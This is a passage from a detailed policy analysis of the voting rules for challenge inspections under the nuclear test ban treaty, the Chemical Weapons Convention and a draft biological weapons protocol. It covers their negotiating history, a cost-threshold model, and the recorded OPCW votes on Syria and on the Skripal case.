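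None of the 12 has to confront the accused state openly. Its allies, however, cannot help it by staying away. They have to call a well-documented request frivolous or abusive in front of the other members, and some may miss the meeting to avoid that embarrassment.

The inspection therefore probably goes ahead in both cases, although the evidence is poor in one and good in the other. The council stops very few requests of either kind, so inspectors have to find out which accusations are true. A powerful state that wanted to avoid an inspection would do better to put pressure on the requesting state before it files, when it has to persuade only one government instead of 31.

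## The test ban treaty: no inspection without 30 votes

An inspection under the test ban treaty needs 30 votes from the 51-member council, so 22 members who vote no, abstain or stay away can prevent it. Paragraphs 38 to 55 of Article IV set out how the council decides and how soon the inspectors must arrive.

### Six days from request to arrival

The council must start considering a request as soon as it arrives. Under the treaty text published by the Centre for International Law, the director-general has two hours to acknowledge the request, six hours to pass it on to the accused state, and 24 hours to finish checking it and send it to all members.

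If a government filed a complete request at noon on a Monday, these would be the latest times for each step:

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday, 2 p.m. | The director-general acknowledges the request |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | The accused state receives it |
| Tuesday, noon | All other members receive it |
| Thursday, 6 p.m. | The accused state replies, if the director-general asked for an explanation on Monday at 6 p.m. |
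| Friday, noon | The council decides |
| Saturday, noon | The director-general announces the team's arrival to the inspected state |
| Sunday, noon | The team reaches the point of entry |

The six days begin when the council receives the request, not when it votes. If the council uses its full 96 hours, the team has only 48 hours left to reach the country, so the secretariat has to choose inspectors and pack equipment while the council is still debating. The deadline covers only the journey to the point of entry. The Protocol deals separately with the onward journey to the inspection area, according to the US commentary in FAS.

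If the council does not approve the inspection, preparations stop and the request lapses. Paragraph 46 does not cover the case where the council lets the 96 hours pass without voting. Since an inspection needs approval, not voting presumably has the same effect as a refusal. These paragraphs do not prevent the same government from filing a new request, for example with better data, but the six days would start again.

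The accused state learns of the request, including the proposed boundaries of the inspection area, up to five days and 18 hours before the inspectors have to land. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it may learn the location only 12 hours before. A long warning probably does less harm under the test ban treaty than it would under the Convention, because nobody can remove an underground cavity in a week, but it gives a guilty state time to remove evidence from the surface.

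### Thirty votes out of 51

Paragraph 46 requires "at least 30 affirmative votes of members of the Executive Council" to approve an inspection, however many members vote against it or abstain. A request therefore passes by 30 votes to 21 but fails with 29 votes in favor, none against and 22 abstentions.

The negotiators also considered other majorities, which would have given these figures in a council of 51:

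| Majority | Votes needed | Share of the council | Members who can block the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 26 | 51.0% | 26 |
| The treaty's rule | 30 | 58.8% | 22 |
| Three fifths | 31 | 60.8% | 21 |
| Two thirds | 34 | 66.7% | 18 |
| Three quarters | 39 | 76.5% | 13 |

The members in the last column can block the inspection simply by not voting for it.

The rule is an exception to the council's usual practice. According to Article II, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the council decides matters of procedure by a majority of all its members and matters of substance by two thirds, unless the treaty specifies otherwise. Approving an inspection takes 30 votes, compared with 26 for a procedural decision and 34 for an ordinary decision of substance.

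Those four extra votes matter because of how the seats are distributed. North America and Western Europe have 10 seats, Latin America and the Caribbean 9, and Eastern Europe 7. Together they have 26, enough for a simple majority. A request backed by all three regions would still need four more votes to reach 30, from Africa (10 seats), the Middle East and South Asia (7), or South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East (8). A Western government might find them among allies such as Japan and Australia, but it could hardly count on all 26, since Russia belongs to the Eastern European group.

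### Whether the two states in the dispute may vote

Paragraph 51 allows the requesting state and the accused state to take part in the council's deliberations on the request "without voting". It is unclear whether either state loses its vote if it has a seat on the council.

The US commentary in FAS discusses only states without a seat on the council, and explains that paragraph 51 lets them present their case but not vote. On this reading, the paragraph grants non-members a chance to speak, and council members keep the vote that Article II gives each of them. The word "may" supports this, because a council member needs no permission to join a debate.

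However, paragraph 51 refers to the two states without any such limit. Paragraph 33, on council meetings about an unsatisfactory clarification, gives the right to take part to states "that are not members of the Executive Council". The drafters could have used the same words in paragraph 51 if they had meant only non-members. It would also be odd to let a government vote on its own accusation, and the Chemical Weapons Convention rules this out. The wording therefore seems to favour a bar on voting, though not conclusively.

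The difference is at most one vote:

| States in the dispute with a council seat | Other members | Votes needed from them if the two states may vote | Votes needed from them if the two states may not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51 | 30 | 30 |
| Requesting state only | 50 | 29 | 30 |
| Accused state only | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 49 | 29 | 30 |

If both states have seats and neither may vote, 20 of the other 49 members are enough to block the inspection. If both may vote, blocking it takes 21, because the requesting state casts one of the 30 needed votes.

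A bar on voting would therefore hurt only the requesting state, since the accused state would not have voted for the inspection anyway. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a bar hurts only the accused state.

In a dispute between major powers, both states would probably have seats on the council. At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen by criteria such as the number of monitoring stations they host, their technical expertise and their contribution to the budget. The Acronym Institute says this satisfied the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), which were likely to rank high on these criteria. If the United States accused China, the two could argue about paragraph 51 during the 96 hours. The council could avoid this by settling the question in its rules of procedure, which it must draw up and submit to the conference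 of all members for approval.

### Votes after the inspection has begun

The council votes again while the inspectors are at work, and it does not always use a green-light vote. Paragraphs 47 to 50 of the treaty text from the Centre for International Law combine both kinds of rule:

| Decision | Deadline | Result if the council does nothing | Votes needed to change that result |
|---|---|---|---|
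| Starting the inspection | 96 hours | No inspection | 30 for the inspection |
| Continuing after the progress report | 72 hours | The inspection continues | 26 against continuing |
| Drilling | 72 hours | No drilling | 26 for drilling |
| Extending the inspection beyond 60 days | 72 hours | No extension | 26 for the extension |
| Ending the inspection early on the team's advice | 72 hours | The inspection ends | 34 against ending it |

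The inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all members votes to stop it. If exactly 30 members approved the inspection, 21 did not, so at least five of the original supporters would have to change their minds. They might do so if the first weeks produced nothing suspicious. The inspected state could no longer rely on abstentions, because 26 governments would have to vote openly to end the inspection.

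The Protocol limits what the team may do in the first 25 days. FAS says an inspection could therefore have two phases, with a quick investigation first and more thorough work afterwards if necessary.

The team needs a separate vote to drill for radioactive samples underground, whenever it proposes to do so. It can also ask for up to 70 more days, but it must state which techniques it intends to use in that time. A state does not have to accept two inspections on its territory at once, so a request about a second site could have to wait up to 130 days for the first inspection to finish.

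If the council split 25 to 25 with one abstention after the progress report, opponents could not stop the inspection, and supporters could not authorise drilling or an extension. The inspectors would stay until the sixtieth day and might have to leave without the samples they needed.

Once the inspection has passed the 25-day stage, the team can recommend ending it early. The recommendation takes effect unless two thirds of the council vote against it, so 18 members can let the inspectors leave by not voting against it. The high threshold makes it difficult for a political majority to keep an inspection going when the inspectors see no point in it.

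Only the inspectors can propose drilling, extending the inspection or ending it early. The requesting state may argue its case in the council, but it no longer controls the inspection after the first vote.

### Opening positions in the negotiations

According to Johnson, the United States proposed three-phase inspections in June 1994 and reduced the phases to two in the summer of 1995. A limited first phase would get inspectors to the site quickly, and a more intrusive one would follow only if doubt remained. A state would have to request each phase, and the United States expected this to limit costs and abuse. Russia and Britain preferred a single request and a single decision. China and France were open to phases but wanted to change the American plan considerably.

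The United States wanted a red-light filter, meaning that an inspection would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. The Acronym Institute reports that a majority would have been enough to stop one. But according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), John Holum, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled in a speech on 1 August 1996 that the United States had wanted inspections to proceed automatically unless two thirds of the council voted no. Holum is the better source for his own government's policy, although it may have changed during the talks. In a council of 51, his version would have required 34 votes to stop an inspection, and 18 members could have prevented that by abstaining.

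China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and some other non-aligned states wanted a green-light vote requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. They feared that other governments would use inspections for political harassment or for spying on military sites.

These governments agreed on the principle but, as Johnson describes, not on the details. China wanted up to three weeks to consider the request and prepare the inspection. It would then have allowed a first phase of up to 15 days and a second of up to 30, each with its own two-thirds vote. Russia wanted one two-thirds vote within seven days of the request and an inspection of no more than 40 days. Under its proposal, if the inspectors needed to drill, the director-general would decide, the council would confirm the decision, and the team would get another 50 days.

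The United States worried about delay as well as the number of votes, and China's timetable shows why. Consideration and preparation would have taken three weeks, but China's own experts expected the xenon-133 to disappear after two. Russia's plan was much less damaging because it allowed seven days for a decision, only three more than the final treaty does.

### The Iranian and Australian drafts

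In January 1996 the negotiating text still contained about 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. In February, Iran and Australia each submitted a complete draft treaty to show what a compromise might look like. Both divided inspections into two phases and made the first fairly easy to obtain. According to the Acronym Institute, the first phase would have consisted of visual inspection, overflights and more focused monitoring.

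Iran's draft accepted only requests based on monitoring system data, and the first phase would go ahead unless three quarters of the council voted to stop it. Australia's draft accepted any kind of information, but the voting rule depended on the kind. If a request was based on monitoring system data, two thirds of the council could vote to stop the inspection (a red-light filter). If it was based solely on a state's national technical means, two thirds had to vote in favour (a green-light vote). Both drafts required a two-thirds vote in favour before the second phase could begin.

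The two countries also proposed councils of different sizes, 65 members for Iran and 41 for Australia. Assuming that the majorities applied to all members, the first phase would have worked as follows:

| Draft and evidence | Votes that decide the matter | Members who can prevail by not voting |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, monitoring system data | 49 to stop the inspection | 17 can save it |
| Australia, monitoring system data | 28 to stop the inspection | 14 can save it |
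| Australia, national technical means alone | 28 to approve the inspection | 14 can block it |

Under the Australian draft, the same 14 abstentions could have saved or blocked an inspection, depending on where the evidence came from. More surprisingly, the Iranian draft's red-light filter was harder to overturn than the one the United States wanted. This suggests that much of the opposition to easy inspections was aimed at intelligence that only a few states could collect. Iran was willing to make an inspection almost automatic if every member could examine the data behind the request.

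The Australian rule would have encouraged governments to attach some data from the monitoring system to every request. A state with a convincing satellite image and one faint seismic signal from the system could have claimed that its evidence was not solely national. Somebody would have had to decide within days, probably in the middle of a political dispute, whether the signal supported the accusation. Iran's rule was simpler, but it would have prevented any inspection of an explosion that the system had missed.

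Most delegations welcomed the drafts, though not every solution in them. According to the Acronym Institute, China warned against an artificial climate of urgency, and India called the drafts mere national positions.

Both drafts would have made it easy to start an inspection and hard to move on to the intrusive stage. The final treaty makes it hard to start one, but the inspection then continues unless a majority objects. For a government with good evidence, the drafts would probably have been better at the outset, when the evidence disappears fastest.

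### From a simple majority to 30 votes

Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the talks, was not yet ready to choose between the positions when he presented an outline on 28 March 1996, which listed on-site inspections as one of six outstanding issues. His first full draft, on 28 May, required a vote to approve an inspection before it could go ahead, but only by a simple majority. This put the draft between the American and Chinese positions.

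According to Johnson, the American delegation said it could "live with" this, while China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said China would not. Britain, France and Russia were prepared to accept a three-fifths majority, but, according to the Acronym Institute, only if China accepted national technical information in requests. The United States refused to go beyond a simple majority, and Ramaker's revised text of 28 June left the rule unchanged. Sha then warned that China could not sign the treaty.

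The two sides explained their positions in public speeches on 1 August, three days after China had conducted a nuclear test. The Conference on Disarmament published both speeches in its record. Holum urged delegations to adopt Ramaker's text without change. He noted that a quarter of the council was in effect enough to authorise an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and said that the United States had already gone as far as it could by accepting a rule less favourable to inspections. He also argued that any concession to one side on the voting rule would largely be a loss for the other.

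Sha welcomed the removal of the red-light filter but called a simple majority insufficient. He pointed out that the council could decide only procedural matters by simple majority, and said nobody had answered when he asked what would count as a matter of substance if an inspection did not. His point about the treaty's categories was fair, although the negotiators were free to make an exception. He also objected to inspectors who would come and go "like international tourists".

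Sha argued that a stricter vote would do no harm. He said that remote sensors can detect nuclear explosions, unlike breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the council has evidence to examine before it decides. He also claimed that responsible governments would approve any request with convincing data, so even a four-fifths majority would not protect a state that had carried out a test from inspection.

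Both arguments are strongest for a large explosion, when an inspection is least necessary. If the monitoring network has recorded an unmistakable nuclear test, most governments will know what happened before any inspector arrives. Inspections are more useful after a small or ambiguous event, but each additional vote is then harder to get, because honest council members may disagree about the data and cautious ones may prefer to abstain. Sha also overlooked that governments might believe an accusation and still decline to support it, for instance because they depended on the accused state for trade or protection.

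He then formally proposed a fixed threshold of 30 votes, midway between a simple majority (26) and a two-thirds majority (34). Sha said delegates from other countries had informally suggested the figure before China adopted it. Johnson describes China's compromise as a three-fifths majority, but Sha noted that 30 votes were slightly less than that.

As an alternative, Sha offered a sliding scale. A request based only on monitoring system data would need 26 votes, one based only on national information would need 34, and one based on both would need 30. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, preferred two thirds for every request but said he could accept the same scale. Like the Australian idea, the scale made the vote depend on the evidence, but it required a green-light vote for every request. It also dealt explicitly with combined evidence, though adding one weak signal from the network to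 national information would still have lowered the requirement from 34 votes to 30.

China wanted the higher number because, according to the Acronym Institute, it considered 30 votes the minimum needed to prevent the United States and its allies from approving a request regardless of the evidence. The concern was plausible with a threshold of 26, because Eastern Europe, Western Europe, North America and Latin America together hold exactly 26 seats on the council. But these governments do not vote as a bloc, and the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, acknowledged China's fear without considering it justified.

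The United States gave way in August, after bilateral talks with China and pressure from the other nuclear-weapon states. It did not want to lose China's signature when India was already preparing to reject the treaty. Ramaker included the 30-vote rule in his final text of 14 August and tried to present it as one of several procedural changes. The Acronym Institute and Johnson both describe it as the only substantive change to the June text.

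This late change probably explains why the council needs 30 votes to approve an inspection but only 26 to approve drilling, which may be the most intrusive technique. The negotiators raised the number of votes needed to start an inspection but did not change the number needed for later votes.

The change also infuriated India, because China could reopen a supposedly closed text when nobody would discuss India's own proposals on disarmament and on the treaty's entry into force. India blocked adoption of the text in Geneva, mainly because of those two issues. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

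For the United States, the move from 26 votes to 30 was a smaller loss than the earlier move from a red light, where members vote to stop an inspection, to a green light, where they vote to approve one. Under the red-light rule that Holum described, a requesting state would have needed 18 members not to vote against the inspection, while Ramaker's draft required 26 to vote for it.

### Whether a vote takes too long

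The United States objected to a green-light vote mainly because it argued that the vote would lead to politicking and delay while evidence decayed or the guilty state destroyed it. Aftershocks and radioactive xenon fade quickly, but according to Johnson, experts at the talks also listed longer-lasting traces, such as surface craters, underground rubble, radioactive argon and changes in groundwater levels. Sha relied on such traces when he argued that the council had time to deliberate.

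China had proposed three weeks for consideration and preparation, but the treaty sets a fixed timetable of 96 hours for the decision and six days for the inspectors' arrival. The secretariat prepares while the council deliberates, and the team would need a good part of the 96 hours to get ready even without a vote. The vote therefore adds less than the full 96 hours, perhaps two or three days if the secretariat is well prepared.

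Even a few days can matter, because the timetable starts with the request, not the explosion. The experts who planned the radionuclide network aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting, within 14 days, an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tons of conventional explosive. If a government waited ten days for such data before filing its request, inspectors might not arrive until the sixteenth day, two days after China estimates the xenon-133 would be gone. A team that left without waiting for a vote might still find some. The government could file sooner on seismic data alone, but it would then have a weaker case to put to the council.

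The deadlines ensure that the council decides quickly, but members can still vote on politics rather than evidence. The deadlines can also work against the requesting state, which has to find 30 supporters before time runs out, while every undecided government helps the accused state. A cautious foreign ministry with no seismologists to consult could reasonably tell its delegate to abstain, and 22 abstentions would be enough to prevent the inspection.

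## How the two voting rules decide the same case

Under the red-light filter of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead if fewer than 31 of the 41 council members vote against it, regardless of how many vote for it, abstain or stay away. Under the green-light vote of the test ban treaty, an inspection goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 council members vote for it, regardless of whether the others vote against it, abstain or stay away.

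### One division, two results

If each council splits 40 per cent for an inspection, 40 per cent against and 20 per cent abstaining, the two rules give opposite results, even if the evidence is identical. In the chemical weapons council, the split is about 16 for, 16 against and 9 abstaining. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so it goes ahead. In the test ban council, the split is about 20 for, 20 against and 11 abstaining. Approving an inspection takes 30 votes, so the request lapses.

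Because the councils differ in size, both thresholds are given here as shares. Stopping an inspection under the red-light filter takes 75.6 per cent of the chemical weapons council, and approving one under the green-light vote takes 58.8 per cent of the test ban council. If at least 58.8 per cent vote for an inspection, it goes ahead under both rules, because at most 41.2 per cent can vote against it. If at least 75.6 per cent vote against, the request fails under both rules, because at most 24.4 per cent can vote in favour. With any other split, the inspection goes ahead under the red-light filter and fails under the green-light vote.

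In a council of 41 where everyone votes for or against, a request needs 11 supporters under the red-light filter and 25 under the share of votes the test ban treaty requires, so the two rules give different results when it has 11 to 24 supporters. Abstentions widen this range. If all 41 members abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the red-light filter with no supporters.

Under the green-light vote, the requesting state loses a vote it needs when a supporter abstains, but an opponent's abstention changes nothing. Under the red-light filter, only an opponent's abstention matters, because the accused state loses a vote it needs to block the inspection. The chemical weapons council's ordinary two-thirds decisions work like a green-light vote. FDD's *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a Washington think tank's memo arguing for a harder line on Russia, points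 out that abstaining in those decisions can amount to voting no.

### When an inspection is worth its cost

The council doesn't know whether the accused state has broken the treaty. At best it can estimate the probability of a violation, p, and consider the harm each possible mistake would do. F is the harm from a needless inspection, which includes the disruption, the risk to unrelated secrets and the insult to an innocent government. M is the harm from missing a violation, such as a hidden stock of nerve agent.

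If the council orders an inspection, it makes a mistake only if the state is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it refuses, it makes a mistake only if the state is guilty, and the expected cost is pM. Inspecting is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F/(F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the council should inspect whenever it thinks a violation is more than 10 per cent likely. With F = 1 and M = 1, the threshold is 1/2, and the accusation has to be more likely true than false. A council that puts the probability at 30 per cent should therefore decide differently in the two cases:

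| Costs | Threshold | Expected cost of inspecting | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 1, M = 9 | 10% | 0.7 | 2.7 | Inspect |
| F = 1, M = 1 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | Refuse |

A default matters most when members are unsure, have no instructions or would rather not take part. It should produce the result those members would want if they had weighed the possible harms. A member who sees a 30 per cent chance of a violation should want an inspection if missing a violation is nine times as harmful as inspecting unnecessarily, but not if the two are equally harmful. The red-light filter therefore suits the first case, because members who do nothing let the inspection go ahead. A green-light vote suits the second, because the requesting state has to produce enough evidence to persuade doubtful members.

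The formula assumes that inspectors always find a violation if there is one. If they find it only with probability d, the threshold becomes F/(F + dM). When d is one half, the threshold rises from 10 to about 18 per cent in the first case and from 50 to about 67 per cent in the second. An inspection that misses a real violation may also do harm. FDD supports the idea of a challenge inspection in Russia but warns that Moscow could hide its stocks beforehand and then cite the inspectors' failure to find them as proof of innocence. If that danger is large, a weak request can be worse than none, even when M is high.

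Nobody can measure F and M, and governments disagree about them. A state with many secret military sites will put F high. A state within range of its neighbour's missiles will put M high, and may care little about the neighbour's embarrassment. There is some reason to set a higher threshold under the test ban treaty, because the large search area and long stay make a needless inspection expensive. But a government that thinks a missed nuclear test is nine times worse than a needless inspection should still prefer the red-light filter. The United States preferred it in the negotiations.

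### What a vote tells the council about the evidence

Members' votes depend on how they weigh the two costs as well as on how likely they think a violation is, so the treaty's 58.8 per cent should not be read as a probability. If all 51 members thought a violation 20 per cent likely and considered M nine times as large as F, they should approve the inspection unanimously. If they still thought a violation 20 per cent likely but considered the two costs equal, they should reject the inspection unanimously.

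A vote could still be a good way to pool judgments if members made them independently, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. If each of 41 members has a 60 per cent chance of judging an accusation correctly, and none copies another, a simple majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If the members instead belong to three blocs of similar size, and each bloc follows its leader, the council has only three independent judgments. The majority is then right about 65 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than the 60 per cent for a single government. If the leaders vote for their friends without looking at the evidence, the result does not indicate whether the accusation is true.

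Voting in the chemical weapons organisation shows clear signs of such blocs. FDD examined 29 recorded votes between October 2018 and March 2021 and found 27 members that often voted with Russia and 38 that often abstained. The Western side is at least as disciplined. *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the chemical disarmament blog The Trench, covers the two main conference votes on Syria, in 2018 and 2021, and reports that in each, 28 of the 29 members of the Western group voted in favour and one abstained. It attributes much of this unity to European Union coordination.

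FDD also recommends that Washington use its relations with the abstainers to win their votes. It suggests that Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority might be open to persuasion because they want American funding, and that Sudan badly needs it. This may be sensible diplomacy, but a vote won this way does not make it more likely that the accused state has chemical weapons. The same is true of votes Russia wins by similar means.

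The council's records suggest that members' positions rarely change. Official reports list every member's vote on two decisions about Syria, one in November 2016 and the other in July 2020. Of the 32 governments that sat on the council both times, 30 voted the same way on both. Ghana went from abstaining to voting in favour, and Sudan went from voting against to abstaining. Alliances may explain this consistency, but a member that judged the evidence honestly might also have voted the same way twice, because both decisions were directed at the same government and investigators had found against it each time.

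The reasons governments gave are more telling, because several had nothing to do with whether Syria was guilty. In 2016 Russia objected to sending inspectors into restricted military sites during a war, and asked who would guarantee their safety. This argument was about F, and it had some merit. China's *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) opens with a complaint that some members had forced through an earlier decision by a vote. A government can hold either view while privately believing the accusation is true.

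### The votes on Syria

In the absence of votes on real requests, the chemical weapons organisation's divisions over accusations against Syria can serve as rough test cases.

In July 2020 the council condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and gave it 90 days to declare what it still had. OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Fourth Session of the Executive Council* (2020) records 29 votes in favour, 3 against (China, Iran and Russia) and 9 abstentions. If the vote had been on an inspection request, the request would have passed under the red-light filter, because 31 votes are needed to block one. It would also have passed under a green-light vote, which would need 25 of the council's 41 votes if it required the same share as the test ban treaty. Under that rule, though, five of the 29 supporters could have defeated the request by abstaining.

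Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference of all members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* and The Trench both report 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Another 14 members were absent or had lost their vote over unpaid contributions, and 43 had not registered for the meeting. The decision passed because the conference counts only yes and no votes and needs two thirds of them, and 87 of 102 is 85.3 per cent.

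The 87 votes in favour came from 45.1 per cent of the 193 members. A green-light vote at 58.8 per cent would have required 114 votes, so the request would have failed by 27. Under the red-light filter, opponents would have needed 145 votes to stop the request, and they had 15. Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* reports that the Syrian foreign ministry called the decision illegitimate because only 45 per cent of the members had voted for it. Fewer than 8 per cent of the members had voted against it.

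Other recorded votes fit the pattern:

| Vote | For | Against | Neither | For, as a share of all members | Red-light filter | Green-light vote at 58.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, November 2016 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 68.3% | Inspection | Inspection |
| Conference, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 87 | 42.5% | Inspection | No inspection |
| Council, July 2020 | 29 | 3 | 9 | 70.7% | Inspection | Inspection |
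| Conference, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 91 | 45.1% | Inspection | No inspection |
| Conference, late 2023 | 69 | 10 | 114 | 35.8% | Inspection | No inspection |

The June 2018 vote set up a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024) reports the 2023 vote, which recommended limits on exports that could help Syria's weapons programme. The 2023 vote drew 45 abstentions, more than any other recorded vote in the organisation.

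Counting all 193 members somewhat disadvantages the requesting state, because the test ban treaty gives the decision to a council of 51, whose members are more likely to attend. The Trench notes that the members of the chemical weapons council all keep a permanent delegation in The Hague, while many other states do not. Counting only the 136 states that took part in April 2021 raises support to 64 per cent, and the request passes.

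The regional figures allow a rough estimate of the vote in the test ban council. In April 2021, 28 of 29 Western members voted in favour, as did 18 of 23 from Eastern Europe, 14 of 33 from Latin America and the Caribbean, 16 of 56 from Asia and 11 of 52 from Africa. Applied to the test ban council's seats, with the Asian share used for both of its Asian regions, these shares give about 25 votes. Excluding the states that had not registered raises the estimate to about 30, the number required. The two treaties divide the regions differently, so the estimate could easily be off by several votes. It suggests that a request backed by overwhelming evidence could have passed or failed depending on which governments held the seats.

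The accusation was correct. After President Assad's government fell in 2024, Syria opened undeclared sites to inspectors, and in May 2026 the organisation announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Refusing an inspection would therefore have been the harmful mistake, M. Because Syria was guilty, this case doesn't show how either rule would treat an innocent state.

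### How far the Syrian votes can be trusted

Both main votes followed published findings. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) quotes the April 2020 conclusion of the organisation's investigators that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian forces had carried out several attacks. The council had three months to consider this before it voted. A second report appeared nine days before the conference vote in 2021. A council that receives an inspection request would normally have only one government's evidence and a few hours or days to study it. Support would presumably be lower, and the July 2020 vote passed with just four votes to spare.

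FDD observes that governments seldom call a vote unless they already know they have the majority. Weak proposals are therefore mostly missing from the figures, so the recorded votes probably overstate support for this reason too. Support also depends on which country is accused. FDD thinks Washington and its allies fear defections if they propose measures against Russia itself, even though the same coalition has repeatedly won votes against Syria.

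On the other hand, members may find it easier to approve an inspection than a punishment. Some of the 34 states that abstained on suspending Syria's rights might have agreed to let inspectors look at a site. The vote of November 2016 is the most useful here because it concerned inspections. The council ordered the secretariat to inspect the Syrian sites that an earlier investigation had linked to chemical attacks. It also ordered inspections twice a year at two Syrian research centres, Barzah and Jamrayah, with access to every room. OPCW's *Report of the Eighty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2016) gives 28 votes in favour, the minimum needed for a two-thirds majority. If one of those 28 members had abstained, the decision would have failed, even though only four members voted against it. But this decision also rested on published findings, and the council stated in the text that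 it set no precedent.

In April 2018, the council voted on a different kind of proposal. A month earlier, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, had been attacked with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain had blamed Russia. Russia asked the council to approve a joint investigation with Britain, which Britain called "ludicrous". The proposal needed the support of two thirds of the council (Security Council Report, 2018). It failed, with 6 members in favour, 15 against, 17 abstaining, 2 absent and 1 not entitled to vote (UK government, *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*, 2018).

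If Russia had asked to inspect a British laboratory, those votes could not have stopped it. Neither country could have voted, so the 14 remaining opponents would have needed 17 more votes from the 19 members that abstained or stayed away. If the opponents were right that the proposal had no merit, p was close to zero and an inspection would have been a waste even if M were nine times F. The red-light filter protects accusers with few allies, including governments that make an accusation to distract from their own conduct.

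The comparison isn't quite fair to the red-light filter, because members knew in 2018 that abstaining would help defeat the proposal. Under the red-light filter, abstaining would have helped it succeed, so some of the 17 might have voted no. Many might still have abstained, though. The day before the vote, Arms Control Law predicted that Russia would court non-aligned governments that were wary of being drawn into a struggle between Moscow and Washington. Such governments want above all to avoid taking sides, and their abstentions help whichever side the default favours.

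States also moved toward abstaining between the conference votes of 2018 and 2021. According to The Trench, eight switched from no to abstaining and six from yes to abstaining, while only two switched from no to yes and none from yes to no. Under a green-light vote, the eight former opponents' abstentions would not have helped the requesting state, but losing the six supporters would have hurt it. Under the red-light filter, the accused state would have lost eight votes, and the six former supporters' abstentions would have made no difference.

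### Who pays for a high threshold

The usual theory of supermajority rules comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. It weighs two drawbacks of deciding as a group. The first is the risk of being outvoted and having to live with a harmful decision, which falls as the required majority rises and disappears under unanimity. The second is the effort and concessions needed to reach a decision. These rise with the required majority, because the proposer has to persuade more people and the last few can demand a lot for their agreement. A sensible group picks the majority at which the two drawbacks together are smallest.

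According to the theory, raising the voting threshold has opposite effects on inspections under the two rules. Under a green-light vote, the requesting state has to collect enough votes to approve the inspection, so a higher threshold makes its task harder and lowers the accused state's risk of having to admit inspectors against its will. Under a red-light filter, the accused state has to collect enough votes to block the inspection, so a higher threshold lowers the requesting state's risk of being outvoted. In a council of 41, raising the threshold from two thirds to three quarters increases the votes needed from 28 to 31 under either rule. This makes inspections rarer under a green-light vote and easier to obtain under a red-light filter.

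If the council splits evenly under the red-light filter, with 16 members for the inspection, 16 against and 9 abstaining, the accused state needs 15 more votes to stop the inspection. It would have to win over all nine abstainers and six governments that had supported the inspection. If the split under the green-light vote is 20 for, 20 against and 11 abstaining, the requesting state needs ten of the 11 abstainers to vote for the inspection. If one of them asks for a trade concession in return, the requesting state would find it hard to refuse.

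The theory is easiest to apply when the result of deciding nothing is tolerable, as when a club that cannot agree on a new carpet keeps the old one. When a council fails to agree on an inspection, a possible weapons programme continues, and the states most exposed to it may not have a seat on the council. Raising the threshold of a green-light vote protects the accused state partly by blocking more true accusations, which puts its neighbours at greater risk.

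The governments that wanted inspections at Barzah and Jamrayah needed 28 votes to pass the Syrian decision of November 2016. The decision requires the secretariat to continue those inspections until the council decides to end them (OPCW, 2016). Ending them is presumably also a matter of substance, so the burden of finding 28 votes would then have shifted to Syria's supporters, and 14 members could have kept the inspections going by abstaining.

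## Mixed votes, quotas and inspections without a vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty each apply one voting rule to every inspection request. A draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention had five voting rules, and some other agreements have no council vote.

### Five rules for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons but has no inspectors and no verification measures. In 1994 its members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol that would strengthen it. By early 2001 the negotiating text still had about 1,400 brackets around disputed wording. On 30 March the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a complete draft of his own.

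Tóth's draft included a 51-member executive council and two kinds of investigation on request. A field investigation would examine an area where someone might have released a biological agent, or where a disease had broken out in suspicious circumstances. A facility investigation would examine a particular site, such as a laboratory or vaccine plant. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, list the majorities, all of them counted among members "present and voting":

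| Subject of the investigation | Rule | Votes needed if all 51 vote | Votes needed if 11 abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged use on the requesting state's territory | Red light, three quarters | 39 to stop it | 30 to stop it |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Red light, simple majority | 26 to stop it | 21 to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Red light, two thirds | 34 to stop it | 27 to stop it |
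| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Green light, simple majority | 26 to approve it | 21 to approve it |
| Suspect facility | Green light, simple majority | 26 to approve it | 21 to approve it |

The last column applies only if members who abstain do not count as voting, as is usual in UN bodies but not in the chemical weapons and test ban councils.

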